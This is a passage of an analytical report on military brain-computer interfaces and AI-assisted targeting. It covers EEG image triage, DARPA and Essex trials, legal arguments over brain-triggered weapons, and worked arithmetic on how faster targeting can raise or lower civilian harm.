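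The P300 marks a picture as relevant to the viewer's task. Like an object detector's label, it does not establish whose lorry is in the picture or what the lorry contains. The analyst has no time in a fifth of a second to check the image's date or read a report. At most, the BCI helps find an object. Deciding the object's legal status and weighing the harm an attack would cause require information that is not in the picture stream.

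Researchers proposed the method for image triage, which sorts a large set of images so that people examine the most promising ones first. *The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage* describes the problem as a shortage of skilled analysts for a growing volume of aerial images. Software cuts a large image into small tiles and shows them in rapid succession. In *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, the analyst then takes a closer look at the tiles most likely to contain targets. That paper cites earlier experiments in which analysts found targets in large aerial photographs faster and more accurately than by ordinary search.

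Matran-Fernandez and Poli tried to decode a target's position as well as its presence. Eleven volunteers watched grey aerial pictures of London at five, six and ten a second, in bursts of 100, of which ten contained an aircraft that the researchers had added. When attention shifts to one side of a picture, a small response appears on the opposite side of the head, and the decoder used this response to tell whether the target was on the left or the right. Its score was the chance of correctly telling which was which when given one randomly chosen left-hand target and one right-hand target, so 50% amounts to guessing. Combining the signals of three people raised the score by up to 21 percentage points over one person's. This left-right analysis used only pictures that contained a target, so it did not measure how often the decoder would raise a false alarm in a search.

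Object detectors can also search images, without an analyst wearing an EEG cap. *PSAEEGNet*, a 2024 paper on decoding EEG, argues for combining the two because computer vision struggles in complex surroundings, while people recognise objects well but work slowly by hand. This is plausible for camouflaged equipment, which Ukrainian drone operators say their software often misses. But the case for a BCI depends on whether it outperforms both current detectors and an analyst who simply presses a key.

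### Three thousand images in ten minutes

Suppose software cuts a satellite image into 3,000 tiles, 30 of which contain rocket launchers. Showing all the tiles for 200 milliseconds each takes ten minutes. Suppose also, for illustration, that the BCI flags 90% of the tiles with launchers and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a launcher | 27 | 3 | 30 |
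| Tiles without a launcher | about 149 | about 2,821 | 2,970 |
| All tiles | about 176 | about 2,824 | 3,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags are correct because launchers are so rare, but the list can still be useful. If a careful look takes ten seconds per tile, the analyst needs 29 minutes to check the flagged tiles and more than eight hours to check all 3,000. The false flags take 25 of those 29 minutes but do no other harm. The three missed launchers may matter more, and the analyst could look for them by checking the unflagged tiles with the highest scores. The ten minutes is a minimum because viewers need breaks. Matran-Fernandez and Poli's volunteers could rest after every 100 pictures.

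If each flag fired a weapon, 149 of the 176 attacks would hit a place with no launcher. To reduce the expected number of such attacks to one, the BCI would have to flag no more than about 0.03% of the empty tiles, instead of 5%. Showing the flagged tiles again would leave 24 launchers and seven false flags if the errors on the two showings were unrelated. More false flags would probably remain in practice, because a fuel tanker that looks like a launcher will probably evoke the same response both times.

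Brain signals are better suited to stopping an action than to starting one. People produce a measurable response, the error-related potential, when they see a machine make a mistake. Anna Gielas, a Cambridge-affiliated researcher writing on an ICRC blog in 2025, reports early experiments that used such signals to correct robots and AI systems. In targeting, such a signal could pause a planned strike and send it back for review, so a false alarm would usually cause only a delay. But the absence of a signal could not count as approval, because the decoder will miss some errors and the person will not notice others.

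### DARPA's threat-warning kit

The best-known military test of a reactive BCI came from DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a programme begun in 2008 to help troops without drones or advanced radar spot distant threats. *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), a DARPA release, put the miss rate with existing binoculars, cameras and portable radars at 47% or more.

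A 120-megapixel camera on a tripod covered a 120-degree field of view, and software picked out anything that might be a threat. An operator in an EEG cap then viewed these candidates at about ten a second, while a computer recorded which ones evoked a brain response. The camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the operator reduced this to five, and the full system recognised 91% of targets. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%, but DARPA gave no false-alarm figure for that version.

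The reduction in false alarms of more than 99% comes from comparing software alone with software and a person. DARPA did not report how well an operator pressing a button would have done, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the brain. In the release, DARPA also cites 2,304 "target events" an hour without defining an event, and omits the number of operators and the length of the tests. According to DARPA, the software can also highlight events that seem irrelevant but indicate a threat, such as a passing bird or a swaying branch, but noticing such movements does not require distinguishing fighters from civilians.

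The field tests took place in desert at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, in tropical terrain in Hawaii and in open country at Camp Roberts in California. *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011), a release from HRL Laboratories, which developed the technology, gives a similar recognition rate of over 90%. It is dated a year before DARPA's release, apparently by mistake. Both organisations had an interest in the programme's success. They said the technology would pass to the Army's Night Vision Lab, and neither announced that combat units would receive it.

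### Weighting votes by decoded confidence

In EEG-based systems from researchers at the University of Essex, people instead identify the target themselves and report it with a mouse click, and the BCI estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, tested this in two scenarios that they designed after consulting the British defence ministry.

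In the patrol scenario, ten volunteers watched a video of a walk down a dark corridor. A figure sometimes appeared in a doorway for 250 milliseconds, and the volunteers had to report whether it wore a helmet or a cap. In the outpost scenario, ten other volunteers watched a figure approach at night and could wait for a better view, at the risk of a penalty. On average, individuals were right 79.9% of the time on patrol and 85.7% at the outpost.

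Brain activity shortly before the click differed between right and wrong answers. The decoder combined this activity with the response time and the volunteer's stated confidence to weight each vote. If two people vote "cap" with weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and a third votes "helmet" with a weight of 0.9, the group's answer is "helmet".

Groups of two to eight did better with this method than with a simple majority vote in both scenarios. Pairs gained the most, because a majority vote between two people who disagree has to be settled at random. Weighting votes by response time alone also beat the majority vote, so much of the benefit did not need a brain signal. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that such a system could replace the BCI with a small loss of performance. EEG added some benefit beyond response time and stated confidence, more clearly on patrol than at the outpost. At the outpost,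 the figure grew slowly into view, as many real targets do, with no sudden event to evoke a strong response.

The system gives an answer as soon as the fastest member has voted, and can update it every tenth of a second. Accuracy usually levelled off before everyone had responded, so a commander could see when waiting for more votes on the same picture had stopped helping. Waiting for a new picture or another source could still change the answer.

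The volunteers took part alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into every possible group. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* explains that a dominant leader or a shortage of time can spoil a discussion, so keeping members apart has an advantage. But all 252 possible groups of five came from the same ten people, so the results are weaker evidence about other people than results from 252 separate groups would be.

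The volunteers sat in a comfortable chair and chose between two answers, one of which was always right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that strenuous exercise, sharp acceleration or intense mental fatigue would probably make the method unusable. The weights cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. If fighters in an area wear caps and civilian guards wear helmets, a group can identify the headgear correctly and still choose the wrong people.

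### Monitoring the reviewer

A passive BCI tracks a state such as fatigue, attention or workload without the user giving commands. Some research, including *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, also calls rapid image triage passive because the viewer is not trying to control anything, but here the term covers only monitoring. Lubell and Al-Khateeb mention a simple passive BCI that detects the brain activity preceding a lapse in a combat pilot's attention and sounds an alert.

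Gielas proposes that a passive BCI could detect when one soldier is overloaded and pass a decision to another under less stress. In a targeting cell, software would record each reviewer's normal brain activity and then estimate their workload during the shift. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software would send the next recommendation to someone else. Unlike image triage, this method does not assess the target. A person would still study each case, ideally in a better condition to do so.

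The proposal has practical problems. If the monitor takes five of a cell's 20 reviewers off the queue, the time available for each recommendation falls by a quarter, for example from 9.6 minutes to 7.2, which may overload some of the other 15. Reassigning decisions works only if the cell has spare staff or can accept fewer recommendations. It would also be better to reassign them between cases, because a new reviewer does not know what the previous one has checked.

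A stress reading can also be misleading. A reviewer may be tense because she has noticed children near the warehouse, and moving the case to a calmer colleague could remove the one person who saw the problem. A relaxed reviewer may have stopped checking the machine's advice. An army would therefore need to show that the monitor predicts mistakes, not just stress. Gielas presents the handover as a possibility and reports no trial in which it improved a targeting decision.

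She also suggests that stored readings could help investigators establish a soldier's state of mind after a disputed attack. She acknowledges the loss of privacy, since an employer would hold a continuous record of its staff's stress and attention. Reviewers who expect their commanders to use the readings against them may refuse to wear the cap or try to look calm.

### Interfaces that also stimulate the brain

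Two-way BCIs read from the brain and send information back to it. In a prosthetic arm, for example, sensors can measure grip strength, and electrodes can then stimulate the brain area that handles touch, so the user feels the grip. *DARPA Neurotechnology*, a 2023 survey by the science newsletter Codon, describes an implant that recorded patterns of activity in a brain region involved in memory and then stimulated it. In one task, patients saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several others, and stimulation improved their performance by 37%. Researchers eventually tested the implant in more than 40 people with epilepsy, using temporary electrodes.

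Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine a military device in which AI analyses what a soldier sees and sends alerts about threats, along with recommendations, directly to the soldier's brain. They describe much of the technology as being at an early stage and present their scenarios as hypothetical. One suggested remedy for automation bias is for the soldier to form a view before receiving the machine's advice, and such a device would make that harder.

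DARPA tried to achieve two-way communication without surgery in its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme. It announced funding for six organisations, including Battelle and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019). Codon puts the budget at $125 million or more. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* reported that DARPA wanted results in four years.

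DARPA's N3 programme aimed to produce a portable device that could read from and write to 16 separate channels, within a cube of brain tissue about 2.5 millimetres on each side, in 50 milliseconds. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* says that EEG lacks the precision, signal resolution and portability for advanced uses in real-world settings, although the agency had announced the success of an EEG threat-warning kit six years before it launched N3. DARPA warned in its call for proposals that it might not evaluate incremental improvements to EEG.

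DARPA now marks N3 as complete on a page that gives no results. The teams' own accounts describe steps towards a device. Rivers (2020), in *Battelle-Led Team to Mature Brain-Computer Interface for DARPA's N3 Neurotech Research Initiative*, reported that Battelle's data suggested it could introduce tiny transducers into the brain without surgery. Human trials depended on DARPA choosing the team for a third phase. In 2024 the APL team announced that it had identified a new signal, a movement of brain tissue by tens of nanometres when neurons fire. The team claimed progress on finding such a signal, the first of two challenges described by project leader David Blodgett. The second was recording it through a person's scalp and skull.

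A new DARPA programme, Firefox, aims to detect similar movements with light. The agency says that current experimental models have a single sensor channel and produce more data than ordinary computers can easily handle. The Sociable's *DARPA 'Firefox' to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) gives the goal as 100 channels, with a resolution of 50 microns and 100 microseconds. DARPA (2026) published its notice on 25 August, with a deadline of 11 September. If work begins in early 2027 and lasts the proposed 36 months, it will end in about 2030. The programme's stated aim is to prepare the way for such interfaces, not to equip troops with them.

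### Claims of field testing

The introduction to Gielas's post claims that countries such as the United States and China are field-testing BCIs, but the post names no test. The threat-warning trials show only that American researchers took a reactive BCI to military test sites more than a decade ago. They are not evidence of current testing or of use in war. Codon counted at least 40 DARPA neurotechnology programmes over 24 years and concluded that basically none had produced a technology widely used by troops or veterans.

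The evidence for China is more limited. Lin and colleagues' study shows that a Chinese laboratory has worked on detecting target images by EEG, but it was not a field trial. Gielas also cites a Chinese decision in March 2025 to add fees for implanting and removing BCIs to a national guideline on neural care. That should speed up medical use, and she reports that analysts expect the armed forces to benefit, but it is a health policy. The lack of published trials does not rule out secret Chinese tests of military BCIs.

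The British defence ministry's documented involvement is in laboratory research at Essex, which has continued in a joint initiative with the Pentagon on more complex decisions. Gielas says that Israel and Russia are developing military BCIs, and Koecke cites reports of research in Russia and France, but neither describes a device that soldiers use. Koecke also repeats a projection that human-machine collaborations of this kind will dominate military systems by the early 2030s. That date looks much too early, given that DARPA was still seeking proposals in 2026 for a non-surgical sensor with more than one channel.

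## Whether a brain signal can count as a decision to attack

In image triage, a brain response moves a picture up a list, and a person later decides what to do. Several lawyers have asked what would follow if the response itself fired a weapon. No army is known to have such a weapon, so the devices they discuss are hypothetical. The literature is also small. The UN Innovation Network's *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* notes that military neurotechnology has received less attention than the civilian kind, and Koecke and White wrote two of the more detailed legal analyses while they were law students.

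### Two ways to fire a machine gun

Koecke gives the example of a soldier who fires a vehicle's machine gun by imagining a button press, which she calls Mode A. In Mode B, the soldier, who has a neural implant, watches a rapid stream of pictures of the vehicle's surroundings and looks for lawful targets. When his brain responds to one, the computer fires the gun. He can disconnect at any time, but according to Koecke, his brain responds before he is aware of it, so he cannot stop the shot that the response triggers.

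She begins with the soldier's legal status, because the review required by Article 36 covers means of warfare as well as weapons. She argues that the soldier does not become a weapon, since he keeps his freedom of action. A man with a gun fused to his hand would still be a person using a gun. But she counts him as part of a weapon system, and therefore as part of a means of warfare, because the gun cannot fire without his brain. An enemy could fire a captured rifle, but could not use this gun even after capturing its operator. The soldier also remains a combatant, with a combatant's duties.

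The rifle comparison does not establish that the soldier is part of the weapon, because a fingerprint lock would also stop an enemy from firing a captured rifle without making its owner part of it. Whatever the soldier's status, the implant, the decoder and the gun would need a review, and reviewers would have to study how they work with a person attached.

Reviewers have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use. Koecke finds no obstacle to Mode A, because the soldier can hesitate, keep watching and weigh the likely harm, as he could with any remotely controlled gun. She illustrates the danger of Mode B with an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon to shoot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who watches for a few more seconds may realise this, but in Mode B the soldier's first sight of the man could be enough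 to trigger a fatal shot.

Koecke also cites a 2017 experiment in which participants viewed pictures in rapid succession and had to engage people with guns and spare people without them. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. Suppose the vehicle's cameras pass 1,000 people, 50 of them armed, and the operator misidentifies 5% of the armed people and 5% of the unarmed people. The gun would fire at about 48 armed people and about 48 unarmed ones. Identifying every armed person correctly would still not establish that an attack was lawful, since the goatherd in Sharkey's example was armed.

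### The missing veto

Koecke uses "meaningful human control" as shorthand for whether the soldier can ensure that the weapon follows the law. The standard is disputed, and the treaty does not mention it. She takes her test from Jonathan Kwik, who compared other scholars' standards and drew three elements from them. Together, these elements should let a person predict what the weapon will do.

The first element is awareness, which requires the soldier to know the military situation and understand how the BCI works, including the conditions in which his own responses tend to be wrong. The second, which Kwik calls weaponeering, requires him to be able to decide whether this weapon suits the occasion. Koecke thinks training, testing and a proper briefing could satisfy both requirements in Mode B.

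Control in context, the third element, applies once the weapon is in use. The soldier must be able to adjust the gun's settings, for example by limiting how many targets it may shoot in a given period, and Mode B allows that. He must also be able to supervise each attack and call it off, which Mode B prevents because the signal that would alert him to a coming attack also fires the gun. Koecke concludes that the soldier cannot predictably comply with distinction and proportionality, and that Mode B is unlawful from the outset.

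Koecke argues that an army cannot satisfy Article 57 by testing the soldier beforehand, because the article requires constant care throughout military operations. In such a test, he would respond to thousands of pictures in a simulator at Mode B speed and later judge the same pictures at leisure. If the answers nearly always matched, the army could argue that his reflexes already express his considered judgement. Koecke replies that an obvious precaution would still be available, which is to let the same soldier decide consciously. An autonomous weapon might conceivably outperform people, but she thinks Mode B could at best match Mode A.

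Agreement in the simulator would also be weak evidence of accuracy. A soldier who misjudges the goatherd at first sight may misjudge him again with more time to think if he has only the same picture, and the test would count the two matching wrong answers as a success. Conscious control helps mainly because it gives the soldier time to get another view.

The army could still argue that it needs the speed. Koecke answers that a prohibition would bind both sides, so neither would fall behind, and that an army cannot justify Mode B by citing the pace of a war that its own use of Mode B sped up. This is the weakest part of her case, because an enemy might ignore the prohibition, or use a fully automated weapon that is faster than either mode and that her argument does not rule out. Her position therefore has the odd consequence that a machine with no person involved might pass review if it were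 accurate enough, while one that used a trained soldier's perception would fail.

Designers could restore the veto by making the gun wait two seconds after each response while the screen showed the target. That would give up much of the speed. The gun would also still fire if the soldier did nothing, so a tired or distracted soldier would approve attacks by default.

Mode B would probably be lawful in some uses. Reviewers under Article 36 can approve one use of a weapon and forbid another. If Mode B fired only at incoming rockets over open sea, a mistake would rarely endanger civilians. Koecke accepts that critics may object to her including precautions and military necessity in weapons reviews, since lawyers could instead assess them for each attack. Her argument is most persuasive for the case she describes, an armed vehicle that shoots at people.

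### Language, deliberation and reflex

Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, asks whether a person whose subconscious fires the weapon can apply the law at all. Spotting a figure is cognition, but to decide that the figure is a combatant, a soldier has to compare what he sees with a set of criteria, which Noll calls re-cognition. Judging proportionality takes more, because the soldier must also imagine a loss that has not happened yet and weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. Noll finds it hard to see how anyone could do this subconsciously and at the required speed.

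He allows one exception, in which a superior reviews every targeting decision before the weapon engages. But that review would use up the time the weapon was supposed to save. According to the abstract of the published version of *Weaponising neurotechnology*, applying the law presupposes thought that occurs within a single human being and is tied to language. On this view, a weapon that pooled several operators' brain signals would be especially troubling, because no single person would both see the target and judge it.

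Noll tests his position on a hypothetical machine. Researchers would record the brain activity, eye movements and spoken verdicts of experts in the law of war during simulated attacks, then train software to reproduce their decisions. The experts would correct its mistakes, and it would refer unusual cases to a commander. If the law is only the pattern of answers that experts give, this machine could apply it. Noll uses the example to ask what would be lost if nobody had to reason about an ordinary attack, and he does not recommend building the machine. Woodcock raises a similar question when she objects to AI recommendations on proportionality.

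Soldiers in close combat often shoot before they could put a reason into words. Koecke makes this objection to Noll, and adds that the standard commentary on the Protocol describes proportionality as largely a matter of common sense and good faith. If the law required soldiers to reason in words before every shot, much ordinary fighting would violate it.

A weaker version of Noll's claim, which is easier to defend, requires that somebody has reasoned about this kind of situation in advance and that the person who fires can stop if the situation turns out to be different. For example, a commander may have established that civilians have left a street, but a soldier raising his rifle there can still lower it if he sees a child. Mode B allows the advance reasoning but removes the chance to stop. Some reflex rifle shots are also too quick to stop, but an army that adopted Mode B would be choosing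 that for every shot.

### A killing without a voluntary act

White thought in 2008 that BCI weapons were probably lawful in themselves, since no treaty bans them and they might be more precise than existing weapons. He thought it would be harder to prosecute the war crime of wilful killing after a civilian had died. Prosecutors would normally have to prove both a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. They might be unable to prove either if the weapon fired on recognition, before the soldier had worked out whether he was looking at a fighter. The brain takes longer to recognise ambiguous things than clear ones, so a trigger set to the earliest response would be most dangerous in ambiguous cases, which need more thought.

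White relies partly on the experiments of Benjamin Libet, a physiologist who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wanted and to note when they became aware of intending to move. Brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and awareness came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet suggested that people then have roughly 100 milliseconds in which to suppress the act. A weapon that fired in response to the earlier brain activity would not give the soldier that time to stop.

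White acknowledges that scientists disagree about what Libet's results mean. Choosing when to move a wrist is also a different task from recognising a target, and neuroscientists dispute whether the response used in image triage comes before awareness or accompanies it. But the case against Mode B does not depend on Libet being right, because a soldier who became aware of the target at the moment the gun fired would be equally unable to stop the shot.

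Prosecutors could argue that the voluntary act came earlier, when the soldier connected himself to a weapon that he knew would fire in response to his reflexes. Many legal systems convict a driver who knows that he is prone to seizures, drives anyway and kills someone, even though he had no control when he crashed. A soldier whose tests had shown that he misidentified one person in ten might be reckless in a similar way. But the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which recklessness may not satisfy, and the soldier may have connected himself under orders.

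White's remedy is to extend command responsibility to those who approve such a weapon when it creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes. Noll calls this self-contradictory because commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, and if the operator has committed no crime, the commander has nothing to answer for. That is a fair criticism of the existing doctrine, but White proposes to change the doctrine. States could make the reckless approval of a weapon a separate crime that would not depend on anyone else's guilt.

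### When the machine sends the signal

Lubell and Al-Khateeb take a more permissive approach and ask what each device does. A monitor used only for medical care would not need a weapons review. One that can also stimulate the soldier's brain, or connect him to AI for faster targeting, might need one. They suggest that a BCI could address some criticisms of autonomous weapons, because it links the AI to a person who still makes the decision.

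They compare an AI threat alert sent to a soldier's brain to a comrade shouting that there is an enemy on the left. The soldier turns and fires. Because he receives the alert before he shoots, he can veto the attack, which Mode B does not allow.

Lubell and Al-Khateeb are less sure that the soldier would use his ability to hold fire. He knows that a shout comes from someone else and can doubt it, but data sent straight to his brain might feel like his own perception, and he could end up merely carrying out the AI's decision. They call for research on whether users can tell the two sources apart. If users can't, the device would be shaping the intention that is supposed to control it. A review would therefore have to test the accuracy of the alerts and their effect on the soldier's thinking, as well as whether he could have held his fire.

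If a commander could stimulate a soldier's brain or trigger the release of hormones from a distance, Lubell and Al-Khateeb think the commander might be as responsible as someone who gave a direct order, and the soldier might be less guilty. A commander who only received brain data could also have new duties, because signs of an approaching violation may count as something the commander should have known.

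Implants would complicate the enemy's decisions too. A surrendering soldier cannot put down an implant as he would a rifle, and a captor cannot see whether it is still transmitting or directing a drone. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that troops would stop accepting the surrender of anyone they suspected of having one. They suggest an off switch that the soldier controls, and a way for captors to confirm that transmission has stopped without reading the data. They expect the confirmation to be harder to provide, for security reasons.

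### A signal that only flags a picture

Koecke's conclusion does not extend to ordinary image triage. If a brain response only marks a satellite picture for a closer look, a person still decides consciously whether to attack and can refuse. This design also fits Noll's exception, and it largely avoids White's problem because prosecutors can examine the later decision. Noll's point about speed is also weaker here, because triage can save hours of searching even when a person carefully reviews every flagged picture.

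This holds only if the later reviewer has enough time and information to judge each flag. A reviewer with ten seconds per flag and no other source can formally veto an attack but has little basis for doing so. Review also doesn't cover pictures that nobody flagged, which could matter if one of them showed children beside the target. An analyst who reviews her own flags might trust them more because they came from her own brain. No study cited here has tested that, but an army could avoid the risk by having someone else review the flagged pictures.

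Separately, a flagging system may need review under Article 36. Koecke cites the military lawyer Justin McClelland, who considers equipment that analyses target data and provides a target solution to be a means or method of warfare, because it is integral to the targeting decision. On that reading, a BCI that feeds a target list would need a review even though it does not fire a weapon. The public is unlikely to learn the result, since states usually keep their weapons reviews confidential, according to Noll. He also cites a count in which only nine parties to the Protocol had formal review procedures.

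### Decoder errors and neural records

Koecke's approval of Mode A assumes that the gun fires when, and only when, the soldier decides to fire. A decoder cannot guarantee that. Suppose it checks for an imagined button press twice a second and wrongly detects one in 0.1% of checks. It would make 7,200 checks an hour and fire the gun about seven times without a decision from the soldier. A physical safety catch or a second confirmation would reduce the danger but slow down firing. A conscious operator is therefore not enough to make Mode A lawful, and reviewers would need to know how often the decoder gives false commands when the soldier is tired, frightened or moving.

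Gielas points out that after an unintended shot, investigators might struggle to distinguish the soldier's intention from a malfunction or a flaw in the decoding algorithm. Stored brain data could help them. The legal scholar Stephen Morse has argued that neuroscience will rarely matter in criminal trials, because courts almost never have brain evidence from the moment of the crime. White replies that such evidence would probably exist for a BCI weapon.

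A decoder's log would give prosecutors only limited evidence of what a soldier decided. A log from Mode B could show that a picture evoked a response strong enough to pass the decoder's threshold, but not that the soldier took the man in the picture for a fighter, because a civilian in an unexpected place may evoke a similar response. A log from Mode A would be better evidence, since the decoder is designed to detect a deliberate act, but it would record a false command as a command. To tell false commands from real ones, investigators would need the raw signal, the picture on the screen and the exact version of the decoder. The armed force, which might be a party to the dispute, would probably hold all of this.

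In *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, Afina (2019) expects neural recordings to capture what soldiers see, think and feel, and to be used for training, research and investigations. Gielas warns of unauthorised surveillance and coercion and asks for careful consent procedures. Consent is hard to establish in an army, where a soldier who refuses an implant may lose a post or a promotion. Consent to one use also does not cover others, so a soldier who accepts a device that transmits his commands may not have agreed to let his superiors study his fear.

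The loss of privacy could also affect how soldiers decide. Koecke considers the ability to hesitate essential to human control. If a commander could see every recorded hesitation and treated it as weakness, soldiers would have a reason to fire sooner. An army that wanted soldiers to use their veto would have to keep those records from the people who assess their performance.

### Proposed limits

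Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, still find profound gaps in the law, including on combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability. Afina asks for an override that always lets the user reject what the system proposes, and for new legal instruments if existing ones prove inadequate. Such an override would rule out Mode B as Koecke describes it, but it would not help a soldier who could not tell the AI's suggestion from his own thought.

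Gielas reports the view that a global ban on military BCIs would be disproportionate because it could delay treatments for patients with neurological disorders. She suggests narrower prohibitions, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned lasers designed to blind people but allowed other military lasers. For example, states could prohibit invasive BCIs or forbid the use of any BCI to control weapons directly.

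These two bans would cover different devices. A ban on implants would protect soldiers from risky surgery and ease the problem of surrender, but an army could still build Mode B with an EEG cap. A ban on direct weapon control would stop Mode B and also Mode A, which Koecke considers lawful, but it would still allow image triage. States that wanted to follow her distinction could ban only weapons that fire on an automatic brain response. A ban on all direct control may be easier to apply, since inspectors would not have to determine which kind of brain signal a decoder used. Its drafters would still have to define "direct", because a soldier could use a BCI to select a target and leave the firing to an autonomous drone.

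Gielas also proposes measures that a government could take alone. It could make research funding depend on rigorous trials and on features that help to distinguish fighters from civilians. An oversight board could certify devices shown to reduce civilian harm, and their developers could receive faster approval or easier export. No such board exists for military BCIs. If one were created, its certificates would need to cover later software updates, because an update might be enough to turn a system that flags a picture into one that fires at what the picture shows.

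## How faster targeting could reduce or increase civilian harm

A targeting tool can make each strike safer for civilians and still leave more of them dead, because it also affects how many strikes an armed force carries out:

total civilian harm = number of strikes × harm per strike.

Harm per strike, the number of civilian casualties divided by the number of strikes, can fall while total casualties rise. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a month and causes 0.4 civilian casualties per strike, or 40 in total. It then adopts AI tools that halve harm per strike to 0.2 and let it carry out 1,000 strikes a month. Monthly casualties rise fivefold to 200, although the force could truthfully report that it had halved harm per strike.

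To break even, harm per strike must fall by the same factor as the number of strikes rises. If N₀ and h₀ are the number of strikes and the harm per strike before the change, and N₁ and h₁ are the same quantities afterwards, the total falls only if

h₁ ÷ h₀ < N₀ ÷ N₁.

With ten times as many strikes, harm per strike would have to fall by more than 90%, to below 0.04, for the total to drop below 40. If the number of strikes only doubled, halving the harm per strike would keep the total at 40.

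A lower average doesn't prove that any strike became safer. The force might carry out its original 100 strikes as before, with 40 casualties, and add 900 strikes on remote targets that cause another 160. The average would again be 0.2 casualties per strike. To find out whether the tools helped, an investigator would have to compare strikes on similar targets in similar neighbourhoods.

### The case for AI as protection

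In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, make one of the most detailed cases that AI could reduce civilian harm. They draw on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They criticise the debate about AI for concentrating on whether it would attack indiscriminately and neglecting the duty to take feasible precautions. They argue that armed forces should also ask how software could protect people.

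They suggest starting with four kinds of warning. Software could monitor the area around a target and alert the operators when more people appear, since operators who fixate on the target may miss them. It could compare the images used for the collateral damage estimate with the latest ones and flag changes, such as a car now parked beside a house that had looked empty. It could detect that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the operators were following. Finally, it could detect a red cross or red crescent that everyone had missed. Fighters may be misusing the symbol, so it does not prove that the place is still protected, but the alert gives someone a reason to check.

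A false alarm from such a tool usually causes only a delay. The main danger is that operators may treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear and miss something the tool failed to flag.

These warnings also address a problem that accurate weapons cannot solve. As Lewis and Ilachinski point out, a precision-guided bomb does nothing for civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after such a mistake. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes the Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role. Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed the causes of the strike and found that several of their proposed tools might have helped to avert it. This is a useful but weak test of the idea, because they already knew what had gone wrong.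 It does not show how often the tools would raise false alarms or miss civilians in routine use.

Software could also keep lists of schools and hospitals up to date by comparing them with new images and public records. The school in Minab had a public website with photographs of its pupils, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. A program that routinely searched for such websites might have led someone to question the old record.

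Planning tools could help staff choose the weapon and timing for an attack. Staff may have time to compare only three ways of attacking a warehouse, while software could compare hundreds of combinations of bomb, angle and hour. As with Maven's ranking of aircraft, the result depends on whether civilian harm is one of the criteria. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, say that developers rarely build safeguards for collateral damage estimates into these systems and may optimise them for technical performance instead. Language models could flag details that analysts miss, as RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggests, provided they supplement analysts rather than replace them.

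Faster targeting may also reduce harm by replacing less precise attacks. A force that can find a rocket launcher may be able to destroy it with one bomb instead of shelling the whole district. If the 900 extra strikes in the example replaced shelling that would have caused 300 casualties, total casualties would fall from 340 to 200, even though the number of strikes had risen tenfold. A fair comparison therefore has to include what the force would have done without the tool.

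Faster targeting might also shorten the war if the enemy will give up after losing a fixed number of targets. Suppose that number is 1,000. Hitting 1,000 targets in 10 days instead of 100 adds no strikes, so halving the harm per strike halves the total harm from strikes, and civilians are spared 90 days of hunger, disease and displacement. But an enemy may disperse, rebuild or refuse to surrender, and the attacker can then keep striking at the faster pace. American forces struck thousands of targets in Iran in early 2026, yet *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported renewed American attacks in July.

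Tests of protective tools are scarce. Lewis and Ilachinski say Australian field experiments showed that a function for recognising protected symbols was useful. More recently, the Pentagon's civilian protection center developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise, according to Turse. That result doesn't show whether the faster assessments were as good or whether anyone used the time saved to protect civilians.

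Tests may be scarce partly because there is little demand. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces trying to field tools because they could reduce civilian harm. Precision weapons can spare civilians, but armies bought them to hit military targets more effectively.

### How the total can rise

A force whose analysts need a week to prepare each target will spend that time on targets such as command posts and large rocket stores. If preparation takes only an hour, an empty lorry or a junior fighter's flat may also seem worth the effort. Striking these lesser targets brings less military gain, but no fewer civilians live nearby, so more of the strikes are likely to be disproportionate.

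The evidence for targeting people further down the list may also be weaker. In the illustrative city described earlier, about 96% of the people added by a looser threshold were civilians, and a review team of the same size would have less time per person to catch those errors.

Speed also lets one mistake do more damage before anybody corrects it. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a target list come from out-of-date records, and investigators need 20 days to trace the first bad strike to its cause. A force that carries out 10 strikes a day will have made 200 by then, about two of them on the wrong buildings. At 100 strikes a day and the same error rate, it will have made 2,000, about 20 of them on the wrong buildings. The faster force would have to find the fault in two days to keep the number of wrong strikes at about two.

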